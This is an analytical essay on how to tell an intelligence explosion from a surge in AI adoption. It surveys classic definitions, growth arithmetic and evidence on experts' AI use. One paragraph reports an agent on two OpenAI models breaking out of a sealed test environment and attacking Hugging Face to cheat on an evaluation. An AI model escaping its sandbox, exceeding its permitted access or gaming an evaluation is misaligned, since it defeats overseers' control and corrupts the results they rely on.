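# How to tell an intelligence explosion from a change in how people use AI

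## What would count as an intelligence explosion

In an intelligence explosion, AI improves AI, and each round of improvement makes the next one faster, until machines are far more capable than people. The statistician I. J. Good named the idea in 1965. "The Singularity" is a looser term that some writers use for the explosion itself, others for the upheaval in human life that they expect to follow, and a few for any fast technological change. For decades, mostly futurists, science-fiction writers and a few philosophers discussed the subject. Then in July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity", and Elon Musk wrote much the same on X, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (2026).

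Programmers, lawyers, doctors and mathematicians who had little use for AI a few years ago now work with it daily. Seeing experts rely on it so widely, someone new to the field could easily agree with people who say the Singularity has begun.

Heavy use of AI doesn't show that an intelligence explosion is happening. If every AI company stopped building new systems tomorrow, use could still climb for years as offices found more work for the systems they already had, even though no AI would be improving any other. If one company's systems were redesigning themselves at an ever faster rate inside its own data centres, that would be an intelligence explosion even if the company sold none of them. What counts as an intelligence explosion therefore depends on the definition, and the people who expect one have offered several definitions that do not agree.

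### Some basic terms

A model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, computers run the model over huge amounts of text and other data, measure its errors and adjust the numbers to reduce them. Inference is running the trained model to get answers. Both training and inference use computing power, or compute. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare models. An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools such as a web browser or a code editor, so it can work through a long task step by step.

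It also helps to distinguish capability from adoption. Capability is what an AI system can do under stated conditions, whether or not anyone asks it to. Adoption is how many people use AI, how often, and for what.

Even very rapid improvement does not by itself show that AI is improving AI, because capability was growing quickly before anyone could credit AI with much of the work. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, roughly estimates the sources of that growth. The compute used in notable frontier training runs had risen about 4.5-fold a year since 2010. Better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result about threefold a year. Refinements after the main training, such as teaching a model to use tools, added perhaps another threefold, though that figure rests on an informal estimate by the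 AI company Anthropic. Multiplied together, these gains are equivalent to training compute growing more than 30-fold a year. Human researchers with rising budgets can produce all of them.

### Kinds of growth

A change in the shape of the growth would be a sign of an intelligence explosion. Steady growth adds the same amount each year. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor each year, so the doubling time stays constant. In hyperbolic growth, the doubling time shrinks so fast that the curve has a vertical asymptote, meaning it heads for infinity at a definite date. The table gives the year in which a quantity starting at 1 reaches each higher level.

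| Kind of growth | Reaches 2 | Reaches 4 | Reaches 8 | Reaches 16 | Reaches 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady: adds 1 every year | 1 | 3 | 7 | 15 | 31 |
| Exponential: doubles every year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Exponential with one speed-up: doubles every year, then every six months from year 2 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Faster than exponential, no asymptote: doublings take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5 of a year | 1 | 1.5 | 1.83 | 2.08 | 2.28 |
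| Hyperbolic: each doubling takes half as long as the one before | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.88 | 1.94 |

The hyperbolic path never gets past year 2. Nothing physical can follow it all the way, so anyone who seriously predicts hyperbolic growth means that it will last until it hits some limit. The path just above it in the table also keeps getting steeper, but its value is finite on every date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical study from Forethought, argues that researchers have neglected this class of growth, and that growth towards an asymptote is harder to achieve than recent economic models imply. It draws attention to the generation time, which is how long one trip around the feedback loop takes. If each new model needs at least a few months of training, only a finite number of generations fit before any given date, so their finite gains can't add up to infinity,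 though the total can still be enormous.

The path with a single speed-up is the easiest to mistake for an explosion. Its doubling time halves at year 2 and then stays constant. An observer measuring at year 2.5 would find that progress had become twice as fast, and might wrongly conclude that it would keep accelerating. Only later doublings can distinguish this path from a self-reinforcing process, in which doubling times keep getting shorter.

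### How proponents have defined the event

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, considered a machine that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines than people can. Those could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

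Good's definition sets a very high bar. A system that outdoes the best mathematicians but handles a long business negotiation badly is not ultraintelligent in his sense. But his argument relies only on the ability to design machines, which a system might acquire while still lagging people elsewhere. An explosion could therefore begin before an ultraintelligent machine existed. A machine that surpassed people in every intellectual activity but designed successors no better than those of human engineers would refute Good's argument.

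Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, popularized the word "singularity". In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he described it as a moment, caused by greater-than-human intelligence, when people's old ways of understanding the world stop working and "a new reality rules". He listed four ways such intelligence could arise: superhumanly intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, links between people and computers so close that the users count as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human brain. He wrote that he would be surprised if the singularity happened before 2005 or after 2030.

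Vinge's essay comes closest of the classic accounts to treating the use of AI as the event itself. Vinge thought that a scientist with a good workstation could already get the maximum score on any written intelligence test, and that amplifying human intelligence was probably easier than building a mind from nothing. He also expected symptoms along the way, including automation of higher and higher-level jobs and radical ideas that become commonplace within months. Ordinary adoption of good tools would produce the same symptoms, which many people would recognise in 2026. Vinge seems to have seen the difference, since he wrote that without superhuman intelligence we would get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed", and no Singularity. He also described a world in which his prediction fails, where hardware improvement levels off in the early 2000s because people can't automate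 the design work, and a golden age and an end of progress follow.

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, popularized the idea and changed it. *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), describes a future period in which technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that it transforms human life irreversibly. Kurzweil attributes this to the law of accelerating returns, by which each advance in a technology makes the next one easier. Growth rates stay finite in this account, and "singularity" is a metaphor. Answering readers' questions in the same book, Kurzweil also expected recursive improvement, in which machine intelligence would get access to its own design and redesign itself ever more quickly, until people without enhancements could no longer follow. Kurzweil set the date of the Singularity at 2045. *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) puts more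 emphasis on the human side and describes the Singularity as a merger with AI, in which nanotechnology extends our brains with layers of virtual neurons in the cloud.

A merger of that kind is at least easy to check, since people either have cloud-based neurons or they don't. The claims about pace can also be checked, and Kurzweil's own figures support them only in part. In 2005 Kurzweil held that the power of information technologies, by measures such as how much computing a dollar buys, doubled about every year, and that the growth rate was itself rising. The 2024 book reports that a dollar then bought about 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005. Over 18 years or so, that works out to a doubling every 16 months, whereas yearly doublings would have brought a factor of more than 250,000. Computing per dollar kept growing exponentially, but its growth did not speed up as the stronger claim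 required. Kurzweil had also written in 2005 that "We are now in the early stages of this transition". Announcements that the Singularity has begun should therefore be treated with some care, because on a broad enough definition it had already begun by 2005.

The philosopher David Chalmers gave the idea its most careful form. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, writes "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" for one as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs in three steps:

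1. There will be AI, before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

"Before long" can mean within centuries, and "soon after" can mean within decades. Every step assumes that nothing, such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest in going further, stops capable systems from using their capacities.

The argument depends mostly on its last step. Chalmers supports that step with what he calls a proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10 per cent more capable than its designer, a hundredfold increase takes 49 generations. If instead a 10 per cent gain leads to only a 5 per cent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21 per cent. Each AI would still design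 a better one, but there would be no intelligence explosion.

Chalmers regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an intelligence explosion. He still expects the thesis to hold up reasonably well, because small differences in ability between people seem to produce large differences in what they design. For example, Alan Turing helped to give us the computer, and an average person would not have. The comparison is suggestive, but both people face the same stock of undiscovered ideas. A long chain of machine designers would use up the easy ideas as it went, and the comparison doesn't show how fast the remaining ones would get harder.

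Chalmers's paper treats gains in intelligence and gains in speed as independent. If processor speed doubles every two years of the designers' working time, and the designers run on those processors, the doublings take two years, then one, then six months, and the series reaches its limit after four years. Chalmers calls this a speed explosion, and it could happen without any rise in intelligence. Intelligence could also rise at a constant pace. Under the proportionality thesis alone, a new generation might arrive every year, each 10 per cent better than the last, and reach AI++ in about half a century. That could count as a singularity by Chalmers's standard without meeting the narrower definition of an intelligence explosion, in which every round makes the next one faster.

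The other refinement removes the need for a single quantity called intelligence. It is enough for some capacity, such as programming ability, to amplify itself and for abilities people care about to rise with it. Whether they do is an open question in each case. Runaway growth in programming ability might improve scientific reasoning but not diplomacy.

### Three schools, and why evidence for one is not evidence for another

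Yudkowsky (2007), an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, had already complained that people were mixing these ideas together. He sorted them into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a strong one.

The core claim of Kurzweil's school, Accelerating Change, is that technological change speeds up further change, so people who extrapolate from their own lifetimes will expect too little. Its strong claim is that change follows curves smooth enough to predict when future inventions will arrive. Vinge's school, Event Horizon, holds that minds better than ours will make the future different in kind, and in its strong form that nobody can predict anything about that future. The Intelligence Explosion school of Good and Yudkowsky holds that minds able to improve intelligence create a feedback loop, since smarter minds can improve intelligence further. Its strong claim is that each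 improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, like fissions in uranium past critical mass.

The core claims are compatible, but the strong claims contradict one another. Suppose someone forecasts the year 2099 by extending Moore's law, the steady shrinking of transistors, past the arrival of superhuman AI. This contradicts the strong Event Horizon claim, which holds that no one can predict what happens after that point. It also contradicts the strong Intelligence Explosion claim, because machine researchers would change the pace of progress. A long record of smooth exponential progress is therefore good evidence for Accelerating Change but no evidence that an intelligence explosion is under way.

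A little arithmetic makes the comparison with uranium exact. Suppose human researchers make 100 improvements to AI a year, and each improvement makes AI a better research tool, which leads to about half an improvement more. The 100 lead to 50, those lead to 25, and the total approaches 200, so research goes twice as fast as it would without AI's help. If each improvement leads to about 0.9 of another, the total approaches 1,000 and research goes ten times as fast. Even this tenfold acceleration comes from a feedback loop that can't sustain itself, because progress still depends on the 100 improvements that people make. The process could continue without them only if each improvement led to at least one more. (Economic models put a related threshold on a returns parameter, r, the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency for each doubling of cumulative research effort.)

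### The gentle version

Altman's use of the word fits none of the three schools well. In *The Gentle Singularity*, a blog post of June 2025, he wrote that "the takeoff has started" and that the singularity "happens bit by bit". He expected that people would still love their families and swim in lakes, and that each wonder would soon become routine. He acknowledged that AI systems were not rewriting their own code unaided, but existing tools were helping researchers build better ones, which he called "a larval version of recursive self-improvement".

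Altman's gentle version of an intelligence explosion is hard to refute. He describes progress as "one smooth curve" that looks vertical ahead and flat behind, but every exponential looks like that from every point on it, including the exponentials of 1975. If life seems normal, that fits his prediction. If a new capability appears, Quiroz-Gutierrez notes, it could pass for another sign that the transformation has arrived. A long stall in capability or a sudden break would count against Altman, but almost anything in between fits, whether the cause is AI improving AI or companies buying more chips. His post is more specific when it says the pace will change if AI lets researchers do a decade's work in a year or a month. That could be measured, though the post offers it only as a possibility.

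The event that set off the debate in July 2026 has little to do with any of the classic definitions. An agent running on two OpenAI models broke out of a sealed test environment, reached the internet and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in order to cheat on an evaluation. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that this was not a singularity, because the models were still pursuing a task that people had set and could not sustain themselves. The models also did not improve any AI in the process. The breakout is evidence about control and hacking skill, but not about whether AI progress speeds up further progress.

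Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*, went further and denied that current AI has either of the features the idea requires. Their first objection is that AI does not improve itself. A model's weights stay fixed once training ends, so breaking into Hugging Face did not change the model that did it, and people must start another training run to make a smarter one. This is correct about individual models, but it does not refute Good's argument, in which a machine designs its successor and need not change itself. A company whose agents write the code and run the experiments for the next model would have the kind of loop Good described, even if each model's weights stayed fixed. Riemer and Peter grant that models already help improve parts of their systems. Their objection then rests on people still starting and steering each round, which is a matter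 of degree and can change from year to year.

Their second objection is that there is no single scale of intelligence, so "surpassing" people has no definite meaning. This has some force against Good and Vinge, but it doesn't defeat Chalmers's version, in which a self-amplifying ability to do AI research would be enough for an intelligence explosion.

### Three places where the loop could close

The feedback loop can run through different parts of the process of making AI, and Forethought uses this difference to distinguish three types of intelligence explosion.

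In a software intelligence explosion, AI improves only algorithms and data. AI agents propose a better training method, write the code and test it. The resulting model is more capable, or equally capable but needs less compute to run, so the same chips can support better or more agents to look for the next method. Because software takes almost no time to copy, each cycle could finish within months. But the agents need compute for their experiments, and better software does not add chips, so a shortage of compute could slow the cycle.

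Forethought calls it an AI-technology intelligence explosion when the feedback loop includes chip technology. In this loop, AI also designs better processors and better equipment for making them. Each generation of chips provides more computing power for AI research, including research on chips. Each cycle takes longer than it would without chip technology, because a manufacturer has to turn the designs into working chips.

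The full-stack type adds physical production. AI and robots build the chip factories, the power stations and eventually the mines, which increases the number of chips as well as their quality. Altman's post describes such a loop, in which robots that can run the supply chain build more robots, which build more chip plants and data centres. This loop is the slowest to start because it requires construction. It also has the most room to grow, since it can expand the supply of everything the faster loops run short of.

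These types leave different evidence. A software explosion could be far along inside one or two companies while factories, electricity use and the rest of the economy looked ordinary. A full-stack explosion would involve industrial growth large enough to see in satellite images. Companies keep adding chips in all three cases, so anyone looking for a software explosion has to distinguish gains due to better methods from gains due to buying more chips.

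Forethought's writers also use "intelligence explosion" for a scenario that doesn't require a self-sustaining loop. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the number of AI workers companies could run was growing about 25-fold a year. A factor of 2.5 came from more chips and a factor of ten from models becoming cheaper to run. Human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year. Once AI contributed as much to research as humans, total effort would begin to grow at close to the AI rate, and they think a century of technological progress could then fit into a decade. At that pace, the Manhattan Project would have gone from its start to the bombing of Hiroshima in about three months. Their argument assumes only that existing trends continue until AI can replace researchers. Progress might then stay ten times as fast or keep accelerating.

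### From definitions to observations

No definition here mentions how many people use AI. Vinge's human–machine teams come closest, but they have to become superhuman, so a billion users who each save an hour a day would not qualify. Faster research is not enough either, at least for an intelligence explosion proper. If AI research ran at three times its old speed and stayed there, forecasts of what AI can do by a given year would have to change a great deal, but the growth would match the single speed-up in the growth table. In an intelligence explosion, AI's contribution would make successive rounds of improvement come faster, and this would continue when people stopped adding staff, money and chips.

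| Version | What one should observe if it is true | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Good: ultraintelligent machine | A machine outdoes people in all intellectual work and designs successors that people could not | Such a machine exists, but its designs are no better than those of human engineers |
| Vinge: end of human prediction | Superhuman minds, networks or human–machine teams drive progress, and forecasts that used to work fail in many fields | Old trends keep giving good forecasts, or progress in hardware levels off |
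| Kurzweil: acceleration and merger | Doubling times for many technologies shorten over decades, and people extend their brains with AI around 2045 | Doubling times hold steady or lengthen, or no merger takes place |
| Chalmers: step-by-step rise | Each generation of AI designs a better one, and the proportional gains do not shrink | Gains fall from one generation to the next, as in 10, 5 and 2.5 per cent |
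| Yudkowsky: strong explosion claim | Each improvement sets off more than one other of similar size | Progress slows whenever human effort and budgets stop growing |
| Altman: gentle singularity | Capability compounds while daily life feels normal | A long stall or a sudden break; steady growth from any cause fits |
| Software explosion | On a fixed stock of chips, AI-led research doubles efficiency in less and less time | On a fixed stock of chips, doubling times stay constant or lengthen |
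| AI-technology explosion | Chips that AI helps to design also improve at a quickening rate | Design or manufacturing delays keep the rate of chip improvement constant |
| Full-stack explosion | AI and robots expand chip and power production, and output doubles in less and less time | Output grows only as fast as human labour and ordinary construction allow |

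## What it shows when experts take up AI

Much better AI would presumably attract more users, so an intelligence explosion might cause a surge in use, but so could many other things. Mathematicians are a good test case because they took up AI very fast in 2026 and several people counted how many had.

### How many experts use AI

Mathematicians usually post new papers on arXiv, a public preprint server, before any journal has reviewed them. Abrishami's *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, found that the share of mathematics preprints acknowledging AI rose from 4 per cent in April 2026 to 25 per cent in August. For *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, De Bie (2026) checked by hand all 152 new papers in two branches of mathematics during one week of September. Of these, 53 papers, or 35 per cent, reported using AI for the mathematics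 itself, 8 reported using it only for things like language and figures, 6 stated that no AI had been used, and 85 had no statement. By late November about half of new mathematics papers disclosed contributions from AI, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026). These counts cover different papers and use different methods, so they don't form a single series, but the rise was clearly steep.

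The true share of papers in De Bie's sample with AI-assisted mathematics was between 35 per cent, if none of the 85 papers without a statement had any, and 91 per cent, if all of them did. De Bie thinks 35 per cent is probably too low.

The range is wider still in the life sciences. Abrishami's *LLM use is acknowledged almost as often as specialized AI tools* found that about 17 per cent of biology preprints acknowledge using a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. Nature's *Staggering 90% of biomedical papers now show signs of AI help* (2026) gives a figure five times as high for papers published in December 2025. Researchers at Peking University searched 75,000 papers from 2023 onwards for explicit disclosures of AI writing tools and found 76, or about one for every 40 papers they suspected of using AI, according to Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed* (2026).

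The high figures come from the wording of papers. In *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied 1.1 million papers. They had a model summarise paragraphs written before ChatGPT and expand the summaries again, then trained a statistical model on the differences between the human and machine versions. By September 2024 they detected AI's influence in 22.5 per cent of computer science abstracts but only 7.8 per cent of mathematics abstracts, according to United Nations University's breakdown. Abstracts may understate the total. unslop (2026), which makes a detector of AI writing, reports that the same paper scored under 20 per cent on its abstract and over 70 per cent on its full text. With its detector set to flag only 0.4 per cent of papers from 2021 and 2022, it flagged about a third of new arXiv papers. Such methods detect help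 with writing, but they don't reliably separate polished paragraphs from generated ones, and they can't show whether AI contributed an idea.

Outside science, much of the data comes from the companies that sell AI. By July 2025, 700 million people were sending ChatGPT 18 billion messages a week, according to OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025). Educated people in highly paid professions were more likely to use it for work, and writing was the most common work task. Anthropic's Economic Index, which sorts conversations with the company's model Claude by type of work, reported in September 2025 that the share of conversations in which people handed over whole tasks had risen from 27 to 39 per cent in about eight months. In the 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 84 per cent of respondents used AI tools or planned to, and about half of the professionals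 used them daily. More respondents distrusted the accuracy of these tools than trusted it.

### Trying AI and relying on it

Someone who relies on AI would work noticeably more slowly, or do different work, without it. Most adoption figures include people who depend on it much less than that. OpenAI's *AI as a Scientific Collaborator* (2026) reports that 1.3 million people a week used ChatGPT for advanced science and mathematics, sending 8.4 million messages. That is an average of six or seven messages per person per week, or about one per working day. Some people surely sent hundreds, in which case many others sent one or two. Axios' *OpenAI wants to be a scientific research partner* (2026) reports that most scientists and engineers on ChatGPT used it for writing and communication, and the smallest share used it for analysis and calculations.

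Heavier users show a similar pattern. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million scientific messages from 1,819 academics on a ChatGPT plan for researchers. Reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's use. Scientists often asked AI to propose directions for research, but they usually supplied specific questions themselves and asked AI to refine or judge them. They followed up about a third of requests by asking for a clarification, a check or a revision, and did so more often when the request needed more expertise. In a survey, 98 per cent of respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. However, people who have enrolled in an AI plan are likely to be optimistic about AI, and all three authors worked for OpenAI.

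A disclosure can also cover almost anything. In *On AI Disclosures*, Kretschmer (2026) argues that journals should require detailed statements, and gives one for the essay itself. The model found examples, looked for legal precedents, helped with the bibliography and supplied words that Kretschmer could define but not recall. A yes-or-no tally would count that essay the same as a paper whose main theorem came from AI. In Abrishami's mathematics data for August, only 6 per cent of all preprints credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. These made up about a quarter of the preprints that acknowledged AI at all.

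Some people clearly do rely on it. A third-year PhD student called Ragavan told Peter Hall of Scientific American that his way of doing research had changed completely within two months. Tim Gehrunger of ETH Zurich reports in Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026) that many mathematicians now run their drafts through an AI model before posting them. This may already be improving the papers. A search for counterexamples to published claims found none in 36 per cent of 656 arXiv papers from before August 2026, and none in 61 per cent of 137 papers from August and September. The share with a major error fell from 6 per cent to 1.5 per cent. The overall improvement is large, but the drop in major errors is less certain than it looks because the 1.5 per cent represents only two papers.

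Monthly submissions to arXiv across all fields also roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026, according to the server's report *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026). Its moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope", and from 1 October arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. Submissions still rose to 42,152 in October. A researcher who writes twice as fast can post twice as many papers without having twice as much to report. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (2026), an analysis of some 70,000 arXiv papers, therefore examines separately whether there are more papers and whether each paper contains more or better results.

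### What else can make use surge

The share of mathematics preprints acknowledging AI rose sixfold between April and August 2026. Over the same period, the models improved and mathematicians could get them on better terms. In July OpenAI began offering its best models free to 100,000 academics, as described in its *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*. Etiquette changed too. The International Mathematical Union endorsed the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, whose first recommendation to researchers, as listed in Math Scholar's *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence*, is to disclose the tools they use.

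De Bie's count also affected the papers it covered. For all 152, De Bie wrote to the authors to ask for a statement on AI, and several promised to add one in their next revision. Those papers will then no longer count as silent, though no one will have used AI any more than before. The publisher Springer plans to require AI statements with all new submissions by the end of 2026, so recorded use will probably jump in its journals whatever happens to actual use. But a rule may not reveal all use. The Scientist reports that most articles with suspected AI use did not disclose it, whether or not the journal had a policy.

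The table lists the main causes of a surge and an observation that would help to identify each one.

| Cause | How it raises recorded use | What would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Better models | AI completes tasks that it used to fail | People with unchanged habits and tools succeed more often with the new model |
| Lower prices | People who could not justify the cost can now | Use jumps on the date of a price cut, among those who got the cut |
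| Better products | The same model gains access to files, code or search | Use jumps when the product changes and the model does not |
| Learning | Users find out which tasks to hand over, and how | Success rises with a user's experience of one fixed model |
| Imitation | People copy colleagues | Use spreads through departments and among co-authors |
| Employers' orders | Staff have to use AI | Use jumps at firms with an order but not at similar firms without one |
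| Changed disclosure norms | Hidden use becomes visible | Disclosures rise while traces of AI in the wording stay level |

Only the first row involves better models, and human researchers might have made all of those improvements. Personal conviction also affects whether experts use AI. *Generative AI has changed mathematics forever. Where to from here?*, in Monash Lens, is by a mathematician who recently solved a long-standing problem about symmetric networks with a colleague, Saul Freedman, who refused to allow AI in the project. If Freedman drops his objection next year, one more mathematician will use AI, even if no model has changed.

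### How smooth progress produces a sudden surge

The speed of the change in mathematics looks like evidence that something abrupt happened to the models. It needn't be. Suppose a specialist takes 60 minutes to do a task. Giving it to an AI and checking the answer takes 36 minutes, and if the answer is wrong, the specialist has to do the task after all. If checking catches every error and the AI succeeds with probability p, the average time with AI is

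36 + (1 − p) × 60 minutes.

Suppose a specialist takes 60 minutes to do a task and 36 minutes to check an AI's attempt, and has to do the task herself if the attempt fails. Trying the AI first takes 63 minutes on average if it succeeds 55 per cent of the time, and 57 minutes if it succeeds 65 per cent of the time. She should therefore switch to AI once its success rate passes 60 per cent, the ratio of checking time to doing time. A small improvement that crosses this threshold can change her decision when a much larger one that doesn't cross it would not.

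Specialists' switching points differ because their tasks do, but people in the same field do similar work, so their switching points tend to cluster. Imagine 100 specialists. Five of them gain from AI once it succeeds 50 per cent of the time, 15 more once it reaches 60 per cent, another 60 at 70 per cent, and another 15 at 80 per cent. If the success rate climbs by ten points a year, the number of users goes from 5 to 20 to 80 to 95. Someone who saw only the user numbers would think that AI had improved suddenly in the third year, when 60 people switched, even though its success rate rose by the same ten points as in the other years.

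The switch can also happen without any improvement in the model. If software for checking answers cuts the 36 minutes to 15, the specialist gains from any AI that succeeds more than a quarter of the time. Mathematicians have such software, called proof assistants, which verify a proof line by line once a person or an AI has written it in a formal language. Proof assistants don't remove all the work, because mathematicians still want to understand the proof. Konstantin Kakaes of Quanta reports in *Transformation* that, after an AI-assisted result about the six-dimensional sphere passed a formal check, the geometer Mohammed Abouzaid told him the effort to digest it had "just begun".

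If the threshold account is right, growth in AI use should slow once most people have passed their switching points. If use among mathematicians levelled off during 2027, that would fit the account well. But it would be little evidence against an explosion, because the share of mathematicians using AI can't exceed 100 per cent however good the models get.

### How much of the growth comes from better AI

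It helps to separate the quantities that usage figures combine, such as the number of users, the number of tasks each submits and the AI's success rate. Suppose 1,000 people each give an AI 10 tasks a month and it succeeds at 40 per cent of them, completing 4,000. A year later it has twice as many users, each gives it three times as many tasks, and it succeeds at 60 per cent. It now completes 36,000 of the 60,000 tasks submitted each month, nine times as many as before.

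The ninefold growth is the product 2 × 3 × 1.5. Because the factors multiply, the fair way to divide the growth among them is by their logarithms, which add. The doubling of users accounts for ln 2 / ln 9, or about 32 per cent, the tripling of tasks per user for 50 per cent, and the higher success rate for the remaining 18 per cent. A chart of completed work would show a ninefold rise, but less than a fifth of it came directly from AI doing a larger share of its tasks correctly.

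This arithmetic doesn't establish cause. More people may have signed up and given the AI more to do because the success rate rose, in which case better AI accounts for much more than 18 per cent. Or it may account for less, because users may have raised the success rate themselves by learning to pick more suitable tasks and give clearer instructions.

An experiment could separate the two. Researchers would keep the old model available, record how people worked with it at the start, and test all four combinations of model and working habits on the same set of tasks. The results might look like this:

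| | Old habits | New habits |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40% | 52% |
| New model | 46% | 60% |

In this invented case, new habits with the old model raised the success rate from 40 to 52 per cent, while the new model with old habits raised it to 46 per cent. People's learning therefore helped about twice as much as the new model did. The gain from the model alone accounts for only a little over 6 per cent of the ninefold growth on the log scale. If the two figures were swapped, the model would deserve most of the credit for the higher success rate. We can't tell these cases apart from usage statistics alone, because in ordinary life people get the new model and the new habits together.

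### How far a surge should change anyone's mind

One would expect a surge in use if an intelligence explosion had begun. Whether the surge is evidence for an explosion depends on how likely it would have been anyway, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the update. Suppose someone starts with a 10 per cent belief that an explosion is under way. They think rapid adoption by experts is 95 per cent likely if there is an explosion and 80 per cent likely if there isn't, since AI was improving quickly and getting cheaper in any case. Out of 1,000 possible worlds, 100 contain an explosion, and 95 of those show rapid adoption. Of the other 900, 720 also show it. The person's belief should therefore rise to 95 / (95 + 720), or about 12 per cent.

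Doubling times that keep shrinking on a fixed stock of chips might be 60 per cent likely given an explosion and only 5 per cent likely without one. This sign would then appear in 60 of the 100 explosion worlds and 45 of the other 900, so the belief in an explosion should rise to 60 / (60 + 45), about 57 per cent. The sign is much less certain to appear than adoption, but it raises the belief far more because it seldom appears without an explosion.

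Collecting more weak evidence, such as disclosures in preprints, wording studies, surveys of programmers and revenue figures, should add little, because the pieces are not independent. If good models at low prices cause a surge in one, they will probably cause it in the rest, so five reports of the same surge should count for little more than one. Five independent pieces of evidence, each as strong as the adoption sign, would raise the 10 per cent belief to about 21 per cent.

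The invented numbers are debatable. Anyone who thinks the surge of 2026 was very unlikely without an explosion would use a figure well below 80 per cent and update further towards one. They would then have to explain why cheap, steadily improving tools would otherwise have spread slowly.

### Why adoption might matter after all

Adoption probably still deserves attention, because experts are hard to fool in their own field, and a mathematician who accepts a false proof wastes weeks and risks embarrassment. Some sceptics have also changed their minds. Kakaes had found language models unreliable, and began reporting on them in autumn 2025 expecting AI to have a few niche uses in mathematics. Within months Kakaes had concluded that fundamental change was coming. Wide use by experts is good evidence that AI is capable, probably better than many benchmark scores. It's weaker evidence that capability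 is growing faster than before, and weaker still that AI is causing the faster growth.

Revenue has similar strengths. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd calls it a favourite "benchmark" because it is the hardest to game, since companies that pay more for AI are probably getting something useful. He put the combined revenue growth of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, at 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annualised 8-fold in the first part of 2026. Growth appears to be getting steadily faster, as it should in an intelligence explosion.

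Todd also points out a more mundane explanation. OpenAI had been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so Anthropic was becoming a larger part of the total. If one company has revenue of 90 that triples every year and another has revenue of 10 that grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 3.7-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.9-fold in the third. Neither company's growth rate has changed, but the faster-growing one makes up more of the total each year. Evidence of a real acceleration would be a sustained rise in the companies' own growth rates. Anthropic's did rise in early 2026, to an annualised 81-fold, but Todd doubted that it could last, because there wasn't enough compute to serve that much demand.

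Adoption can also feed back into AI development. Revenue pays for compute, which companies can use to train better models that bring in more revenue. Use can produce training data too. When an expert corrects a wrong answer, as Liao and colleagues' scientists often did, a company that has permission to use the exchange learns where its model fails. These feedback loops could keep progress fast for years, but they depend on customers spending more and on people building more data centres, so neither amounts to an intelligence explosion by itself.

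Adoption by AI researchers is different because their work makes the next model, so their use of AI is part of the feedback loop that could drive an intelligence explosion. OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents has recently doubled about once a month, according to Epoch AI's *AI adoption and use*. For detecting an explosion, these few thousand people matter much more than everybody else. But spending measures how much they use AI, and their research may not speed up in proportion.

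### Slow diffusion and hidden explosions

The best-known case that AI will spread slowly is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They distinguish inventing a method, turning it into products, and getting people and institutions to change how they work. The last usually takes decades. Electric motors, for instance, did little for factories' productivity until owners had redesigned the buildings and the work around them. Narayanan and Kapoor also warned against relying on headline adoption figures. In August 2024 about 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it took up only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

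The mathematicians' switch in 2026 took only months. This is evidence against slow change everywhere, but mathematics may be about the easiest field for AI to spread in. A mathematician can try a new tool without anyone's permission, can check its output, and endangers nobody if the output is wrong. Hospitals are very different, and Narayanan and Kapoor expected the longest delays where mistakes are dangerous. Ordinary office work seems to fall between the two. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models, including the top two in its capability rankings, on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

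In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), Scott Alexander and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects very rapid progress, replied that professionals were already taking up chatbots without waiting for their institutions. They also doubted that slow diffusion through the wider economy would do much to keep AI companies from using AI in their own research. This seems logically right to me, and it limits what Narayanan and Kapoor's argument can show.

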